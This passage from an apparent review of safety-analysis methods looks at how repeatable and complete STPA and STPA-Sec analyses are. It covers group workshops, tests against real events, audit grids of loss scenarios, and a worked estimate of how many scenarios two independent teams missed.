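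Working in groups seems to help. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) describes workshops at the US nuclear regulator where groups of two to eight people analysed real systems. Groups of about four or more produced the most consistent results, although the report gives no measure of their agreement. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individuals using a different method performed poorly, but their pooled results were much better. Some of the "false alarms" also turned out to be credible risks, so an unusual scenario is worth rechecking before deleting it.

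Sidhu's haul-truck analysis and Ghosh's camera analysis, both discussed earlier, are theses, so each is largely one person's work. A reviewer who cannot commission a second full analysis can ask someone else to find causes for two or three of the unsafe control actions without seeing the original list of causes. If that person soon finds credible causes missing from the list, the rest of the list probably has gaps too.

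### Comparisons with real events

The nuclear workshops also compared STPA results with real events. Participants received a description of a system but did not know about its design flaws or the events that followed. Every group found flaws that the original designers and reviewers had overlooked. Thomas and Van Houdt report a similar result from aviation, where specialists from regulators and NASA analysed real systems before learning what had gone wrong.

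Keeping the events secret makes these tests more convincing than an analysis written after an accident. But the exercises were limited in scope, and neither report includes a count of the real flaws the participants missed or of their unfounded concerns. Thomas, who led both projects, also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*. In the aviation project, most participants believed that STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX problems more reliably than current practice, but they already knew about the accidents.

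None of these studies of repeatability or real events concerns sensor attacks, so they do not show whether two teams would find the same attacks on a car or drone, or whether STPA-Sec would anticipate a real attack.

Researchers could adapt the nuclear workshops to test whether analysts miss attack scenarios. They would give several teams a description of a vehicle and withhold a newly discovered attack until the teams had finished. An older attack would make a weaker test because the analysts may have read about it.

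### What a long list is worth

A large number of scenarios may mainly reflect how much work the analysts did. Qi and colleagues found it unsurprising that DeepSTPA produced more results than plain STPA, because DeepSTPA models more control actions, each of which can lead to more unsafe control actions and causes. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with both fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis in an experiment with 21 students. STPA was the most thorough but also the slowest.

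A long list of hazards or scenarios can still have a large gap. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) notes that CHASSIS identified fewer hazards than STPA-Sec but was better suited to following information through its life cycle. The size of an analysis can also make omissions harder to notice. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, a large STPA of a radiotherapy system, acknowledges that it may have overlooked scenarios because of the scale of the work.

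The best argument for long lists of scenarios is that a reviewer can audit them if they are traceable. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) considers four subtypes of loss scenario for every unsafe control action, which gives the reviewer a grid to inspect. Shimizu and colleagues' 21 unsafe control actions would produce 84 cells. One scenario may fill several cells, and some cells may not apply, but an empty cell needs an explanation.

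This audit is worthwhile, and an unstructured list of threats does not allow it. But the grid covers only what the analysts put in the control structure. If that structure has no box for tracking, or omits the label from tracking's input, the label-switching scenario will be missing even if every cell is full. The reviewer therefore also needs the outside list of attacks.

Two independent lists can also give a rough estimate of what is missing. Suppose one team finds 20 scenarios, another finds 24, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 per cent. If it found the same share of all the scenarios, the total would be

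24 / 0.6 = 40

Together the teams found 20 + 24 − 12 = 32 scenarios, so about eight would be missing. This estimate is probably too low, because teams that have read the same research tend to miss the same scenarios. It also requires both teams to describe scenarios at a similar level of detail, since one team's "sensor reports no object" may cover five entries on the other's list.
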